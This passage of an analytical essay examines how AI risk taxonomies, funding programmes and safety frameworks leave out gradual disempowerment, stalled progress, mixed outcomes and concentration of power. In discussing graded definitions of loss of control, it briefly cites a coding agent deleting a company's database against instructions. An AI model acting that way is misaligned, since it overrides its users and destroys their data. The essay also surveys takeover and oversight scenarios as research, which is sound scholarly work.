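Totals by type of risk would be misleading because the table mixes pledges, budgets and awards, and one project can fit several categories. The table also covers only some of what funders spend.

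None of these programmes has a budget line for gradual disempowerment. The UK's systemic safety grants come closest, with projects on how automation affects operators' skills, on AI training for union workers and on the use of AI in local government decisions. Each project could receive up to £200,000, so the three would have cost at most £600,000. The programme opened before Kulveit and colleagues' paper appeared, so the paper cannot have prompted it.

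Research on a risk can get funding even if no grant category names that risk. A researcher could study gradual disempowerment with a general fellowship or under a category such as alignment. But the researcher would have to persuade reviewers that the project fit the category, which is harder if the problem lies in institutions and the category is about models.

### Did existential risk displace other concerns?

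Some scholars think the framing has already narrowed policy. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three camps by analysing one text from each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction, represents the existential-risk camp, the investor Marc Andreessen represents accelerationists, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critics who focus on present harms.

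Oldenburg and Papyshev ask what future each text describes, who would win and lose in it, what role the text gives to science, and how much people can still change. They conclude that all three camps treat the future as nearly fixed unless society adopts their own remedy. They argue that this leaves less room for policies that officials could adjust as they learn. They also look briefly at AI policy in the EU and five countries and find similar assumptions.

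The comparison helps explain the camps, but it can't show that any of them changed a policy. A single text may not represent a whole camp, and the MIRI text dates from 2025, after several of the policies in question. Its ideas are older, so they may still have influenced those policies, but checking the timing would require the earlier documents. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out.

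Some of their examples also count against the displacement claim. They think concern about present harms informed the EU's AI Act, and they credit the UK institute with balancing long-term and current risks. They criticise President Biden's 2023 executive order for relying on a threshold of computing power and neglecting economic and labour harms. The threshold fits a concern with very powerful models, but the order also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement.

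Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a stronger claim about politics, writing in *AI and Ethics* that the narrative of catastrophic AI is already "materializing in policy decisions". Their own research is a review of 81 academic papers, which remained after they removed duplicates and off-topic papers from the 233 results of a September 2024 search of two large databases. At least two of the three authors read each paper. They found that many papers compared AI with humans, attached probabilities to speculative events, and said almost nothing about the chips, money and politics that AI depends on.

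That is evidence about the quality of the academic debate, though Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that critical work may appear in journals their databases don't cover. The claim about policy comes from examples in their introduction, which vary in strength:

- Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction in a speech in September 2023. This is a direct trace, but in a speech and not in a decision.
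- The Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for harm. This is the best example, since an organisation known for its warning about extinction helped write the legal text. The governor rejected the bill.
- Andreessen and the investor Peter Thiel are said to have used their ties to Vice President JD Vance to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. This is unconvincing as it stands, because Andreessen's manifesto, which Oldenburg and Papyshev analyse, treats concern about such risks as an enemy of progress.

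Existential risk could enter policy without displacing attention to present harms. A more relevant test is whether present harms lost attention in 2023, when extinction risk first became prominent. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, privacy, workers' rights and electoral interference. Prominent critics of AI's present harms, including Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender, gained followers on X faster during and after the spring's coverage of extinction than before it.

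Their organisations did not lose funding either. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000.

Google search data from January 2022 to late 2023 are more mixed. A simple statistical model estimates how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics, controlling for general interest in AI. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their normal variation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations, while searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for AI ethics fell by 0.1. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.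 The model assumes that no other event affected searches for both existential risk and the other topics, which is unlikely, and many people search for copyright for reasons unrelated to AI.

These indicators make a sudden collapse of interest in present harms very unlikely, which agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's later experiments on headlines. They are weaker evidence against slower or partial displacement. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so awards in August 2023 may reflect decisions from before the spring. Funding may also have grown less than it otherwise would have. The figures end in 2023, before the UK institute decided to stop focusing on bias.

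That decision is the clearest case among these of a public body dropping a present harm from its remit. Ministers justified it on grounds of security and growth. Interviews with the officials who wrote the 2023 and 2025 remits could show whether they weighed bias against loss of control, or dropped bias from the remit for reasons that had little to do with either risk.

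## What the lists leave out, compared

The UK's AI Security Institute dropped bias from its list of risks. Gradual disempowerment, stalled progress, mixed outcomes and concentration of power never appeared on many of the lists people use to think about AI.

The table compares how nine schemes treat these four outcomes. "Named" means the outcome has its own category or scenario, or is an item that someone must consider. "Unnamed" means the outcome is possible under the scheme, but only as part of something broader. "Excluded" means the scheme's assumptions or definitions rule it out.

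| Scheme | Gradual disempowerment | Stalled progress | Mixed outcomes | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doom or utopia, in the news | Unnamed | Excluded | Excluded | Unnamed |
| AI Impacts' five grades | Unnamed | Excluded | Unnamed | Unnamed |
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's survey of causes | Named | Unnamed | Excluded | Unnamed |
| UK scenarios, 2026 | Unnamed | Named | Named | Named |
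| OECD trajectories | Unnamed | Named | Unnamed | Unnamed |
| *AI 2027* | Unnamed | Excluded | Unnamed | Unnamed |
| Company safety frameworks | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Unnamed |
| EU code of practice | Unnamed | Excluded | Excluded | Named |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

Only six of the 36 entries are "named", and three of those are for the UK scenarios. Several entries were hard to classify. AI keeps improving in the UK's slow-progress scenarios, so they cover a slowdown better than a complete halt. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett named a gradual loss of human influence, but only the kind that comes from AI pursuing easily measured targets. *AI 2027* describes a small group holding all the power, but only as one possible outcome of its hopeful ending.

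A p(doom) of 10% leaves a 90% probability for all other outcomes, including those that a contrast between doom and utopia excludes. But that 90% lumps together a stall, a deeply unequal boom and a golden age.

A list can reasonably leave out outcomes that fall outside its purpose. California's legislators were writing a law about catastrophes caused by AI models, so a market fall didn't belong in it. A narrow list becomes a problem when people use it to answer a broad question, such as what could go wrong with AI.

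Naming an outcome doesn't guarantee that its harms get attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a large drop in AI investment as one possible cause of the OECD's stall scenario, but the drop would itself harm a pension fund that owns AI shares.

Jedlička points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment, although they differ in other ways, all assume that AI keeps improving without interruption. They therefore leave out the possibility that stalled progress and gradual disempowerment happen together, as they could if companies went on replacing staff for years after AI levelled off.

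### Why the same outcomes go missing

Short time horizons explain some of the gaps. The OECD's trajectories and the UK's main stories stop in 2030. A short horizon makes sense for forecasting, but it makes slow harms look small. If people's influence over public decisions fell by 3% a year, they would still have 89% of it after four years, which few would call a catastrophe, but only 40% after 30 years.

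OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* has a similar problem because it requires a tracked risk to be "instantaneous or irremediable". A slow loss of influence is not instantaneous, and for many years people could still reverse it. A reviewer who applied the rule conscientiously every year might therefore leave this risk off the list until it was too late to reverse the loss. thezvi objects that OpenAI's criteria as a whole confine the framework to specific, named, measurable dangers.

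Keeping only the scenarios that can be measured can remove most of a list before anyone considers how serious the items are. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. They kept only the 12 detailed enough for them to estimate the economic cost. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction, and the researchers acknowledge that this share may be too high because the cost of extinction is unusually easy to calculate. They left human disempowerment out of the study because of its "uncertain nature".

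The state laws and company tests focus on a single responsible actor or incident, which works badly when a thousand employers each contribute a little to a harm. Concentration of power is an intermediate case, because someone ends up holding the power but every step towards it may have been lawful.

Scales from good to bad leave out something different, which is how gains and losses are distributed, because they record an average. Suppose everyone gains one unit of wellbeing in one future, while in another 60% of people gain five units and 40% lose five. The average gain is one unit in both, so a respondent who judges by the average would grade them the same.

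### A count of 74 risk lists

These nine schemes might be unusual, so a larger collection is a useful check. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) built one database from 74 published documents that classify AI risks. They screened 7,945 of 17,288 records, using a machine learning tool to judge when further screening was unlikely to find anything relevant. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts later recommended the other 31, up to December 2025.

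The database contains 1,725 risks. Slattery and colleagues sort them by cause and by type of harm, dividing the types of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. More than 75% of the documents cover AI system safety, failures and limitations, and more than 75% cover socioeconomic and environmental harm. Only 7% cover risks from many AI systems interacting, and only 3% cover the welfare and rights of AI systems.

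The high and low figures are not directly comparable, because the high ones are for whole domains and the low ones are for subdomains. Both of the rare subdomains belong to the AI system safety domain. A document is also more likely to cover a broad domain than a narrow one. The average document covers eight of the 24 subdomains, or a third. If every subdomain independently had a one-in-three chance of appearing in a document, 91% of documents would cover a domain with six subdomains, but only 56% would cover a domain with two. The two best-covered domains are the only ones with six, so their lead may partly reflect how Slattery and colleagues drew the boundaries.

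How often a risk appears in documents also doesn't show how important it is. The database has no information on likelihood or severity, and a risk may appear often only because authors copied it from earlier lists. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents about a single category of risk, so a paper devoted to gradual disempowerment would not count, however influential it was.

Gradual disempowerment has no subdomain, though parts of it appear under the subdomains for loss of human agency, devaluation of human effort, and centralisation of power. Stalled progress has no obvious place, because the nearest subdomain, "lack of capability or robustness", covers systems that fail in use, not an industry that stops improving. Mixed outcomes don't fit because the database collects only risks.

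The classification by cause has a weakness similar to that of the laws and company frameworks. It attributes 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to people. The remaining 21% are labeled "other", which covers both harms from the interaction of people and AI and cases where the document didn't make the cause clear. Many structural risks would therefore be grouped with risks whose cause is unclear.

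### How good would survival be?

Mixed outcomes are hard to fit on a list of dangers, but they could matter a great deal. In *Introducing Better Futures*, the opening essay of a 2025 series from the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that people who want to improve the long-term future concentrate on whether humanity survives and neglect how good the future will be if it does.

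His argument treats the expected value of the future as S × F. S is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, whether through extinction or takeover by AI that creates nothing of value. F is how good the future would be if humanity avoids that loss, as a fraction of the best feasible future.

MacAskill illustrates this with an S of 80% and an F of 10%, which are close to his own views. Removing all risk to survival would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%, a gain of 2% of the best feasible future. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would raise its value from 10% to 100%, with an 80% chance of getting there, for a gain of 72%. On these numbers the second problem is 36 times as large. In general, the ratio is

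S(1 − F) / ((1 − S)F)

which is greater than 1 whenever S is greater than F. Someone who puts the risk of doom at 95% has an S of 5%. With F still at 10%, the ratio is about 0.5, and survival becomes the larger problem. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, his announcement of the series, MacAskill accepts that the argument fails for people with a very high p(doom).

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, applies similar reasoning to maxipok, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0% but make the future 5% worse through permanent authoritarian control. If humanity's survival without that government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without it and 95 with it, but maxipok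 still favours the world government because it lowers the risk of extinction.

Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this, because a permanent dictator, for example, could create a society of almost any quality. In the comments on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their argument, one reader defends a weaker version of the two-way split, in which most permanent changes that lead away from the best futures would destroy over 90% of the possible value and so already count as existential catastrophes. If that is right, maxipok remains a good rule of thumb. Another reader points out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

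The main objection to *Better Futures* is that nobody knows how to predictably improve the long-term future. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view, so he claims only that the two kinds of work have similar priority. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* finds good arguments that events this century could have lasting effects, but no evidence that anyone can tell whether those effects would be good. For instance, a space treaty signed now might prevent a better one later.

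By MacAskill's numbers, the problem of a mediocre future is so much larger than the problem of survival that solving about 0.03% of the first is worth as much as solving 1% of the second. But that difference doesn't justify a project if people can't tell whether it makes the future better or worse. This objection is weaker for concentration of power, which MacAskill lists among the promising areas, because preventing a dictatorship is also worthwhile for people alive today.

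The scale from 0 to 1 has no place for futures that are worse than nothing. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that such futures are possible, for example if they contained vast numbers of suffering digital minds. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of the essays, agrees that the series doesn't discuss them. He says the writers left them out to keep the argument focused, not because they think such futures unimportant. Because F is a single number, it also doesn't show who benefits from a future and who loses.

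### Sorting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reverse the usual approach by sorting the ways humanity might avoid destruction. They start from an argument with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and from this they derive four survival stories.

| Story | Why humanity survives | Main difficulty | What it suggests doing |
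|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | Recent progress and investment point the other way | Very little |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Everyone has to agree, though each country gains by continuing | Use accidents to win support for a ban |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity | Its goals may conflict with human plans to control it | Create conditions in which AI is content to coexist with people |
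| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | More powerful AI needs more reliable safeguards | Prevent accidents and monitor AI closely |

"Stalled progress" is too broad a category for planning, as the two plateaus show. A scientific barrier needs no enforcement, while a ban would need monitoring of computer chips or a strong taboo. The ban would also have to last for thousands of years on the timescale that Cappelen and colleagues use. Either plateau counts as survival, even if it begins with a market crash.

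Cappelen and colleagues also use the stories to estimate the probability of doom. They consider, in order, how likely each story is to save humanity if all the earlier ones have failed. If each of the four has a 50% chance, the probability of doom is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. Getting it down to 1% would require about 68% confidence in every story. They conclude that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to dismiss the risk.

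This method is a useful check on vague optimism, but its result depends on how many stories are used. Someone who merged the four stories into two (a plateau and safe powerful AI) and again gave each a 50% chance would get a 25% probability of doom. The two stories would cover the same futures as the four, so the difference would be another case of partition dependence.

The word "survival" is as flexible as "doom". Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as failures to survive. They don't count a future in which AI systems hold political control but leave people much freedom in their personal lives. Some forms of gradual disempowerment would therefore count as survival, although readers can substitute a stricter definition.

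### Remedies and their costs

A decision tree can avoid gaps by giving every possible harm a place. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell proposed such a tree in 2023, based on who is accountable for a harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* lists its six types as diffusion of responsibility, effects that are "bigger than expected", effects that are "worse than expected", wilful indifference, criminal weaponisation and state weaponisation. Gradual disempowerment fits under diffusion of responsibility, because many people contribute to it and no one is in charge.

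A complete set of categories doesn't help people think of what belongs in them, though, and a label as abstract as "diffusion of responsibility" brings little to mind. Stalled progress also doesn't fit naturally in a tree of harms that AI causes.

The order of the categories can also affect how an event is classified. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort events that kill all or almost all humans. They divide intentional killings among states, other institutions, individuals and AI, and suggest using the first category in that order that fits, to avoid overlaps. An attack that both a government and its AI system intended would therefore count under states, which makes the AI category look smaller.

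*Dimensional Characterization* instead describes each risk along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intended it and whether one system or several caused it. This makes it easier to notice an unusual combination that no list has named. But the dimensions allow 192 combinations (six have two possible values and one has three), and the paper examines six risks.

Graded definitions are a more modest remedy. Stix and colleagues noticed that two leading definitions of loss of control cover very different events. When a coding agent deletes a company's database against instructions, the incident arguably meets the EU code's definition, since the users could not reliably direct the agent. It doesn't meet the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control.

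The proposed solution has three grades. "Deviation" covers harm below about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US assessment of national risks. "Bounded" loss of control is very damaging but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as extinction. These grades would help officials respond to an incident such as a deleted database without treating it as the start of an AI takeover or dismissing loss of control as science fiction.

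The grades are much less helpful for gradual disempowerment. Stix and colleagues meant to rate severity and persistence separately, but they used the same estimate of economic cost for both. Their graph therefore can't show a harm that is permanent but costs little money, as a loss of influence might be.

The easiest fix is to describe the "other" category better. A survey could list several varied examples under "other" or, better, ask people to write down their concerns before they see any categories. The EU code already uses examples to widen companies' search for risks. But examples can also narrow people's thinking, as the mention of extinction may do in the AI Impacts survey. Researchers could check for this by giving different groups different examples.

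These remedies all tend to produce longer lists, which have drawbacks too. Slattery and colleagues recommend that developers use their 24 subdomains as a checklist when they review a product's design. A company with 12 safety staff could assign three people to each of four risks, but only half of one person's time to each of 24. A longer list could also lower people's estimates of the most serious risks, because an even split over 24 categories gives each only about 4%.

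An organisation could limit this drawback by keeping a long list for a brief yearly review and a short one for tests and spending. It would need a rule for moving a risk from the long list to the short one. If the rule required a risk to cross a measurable threshold, gradual disempowerment would probably never reach the short list.
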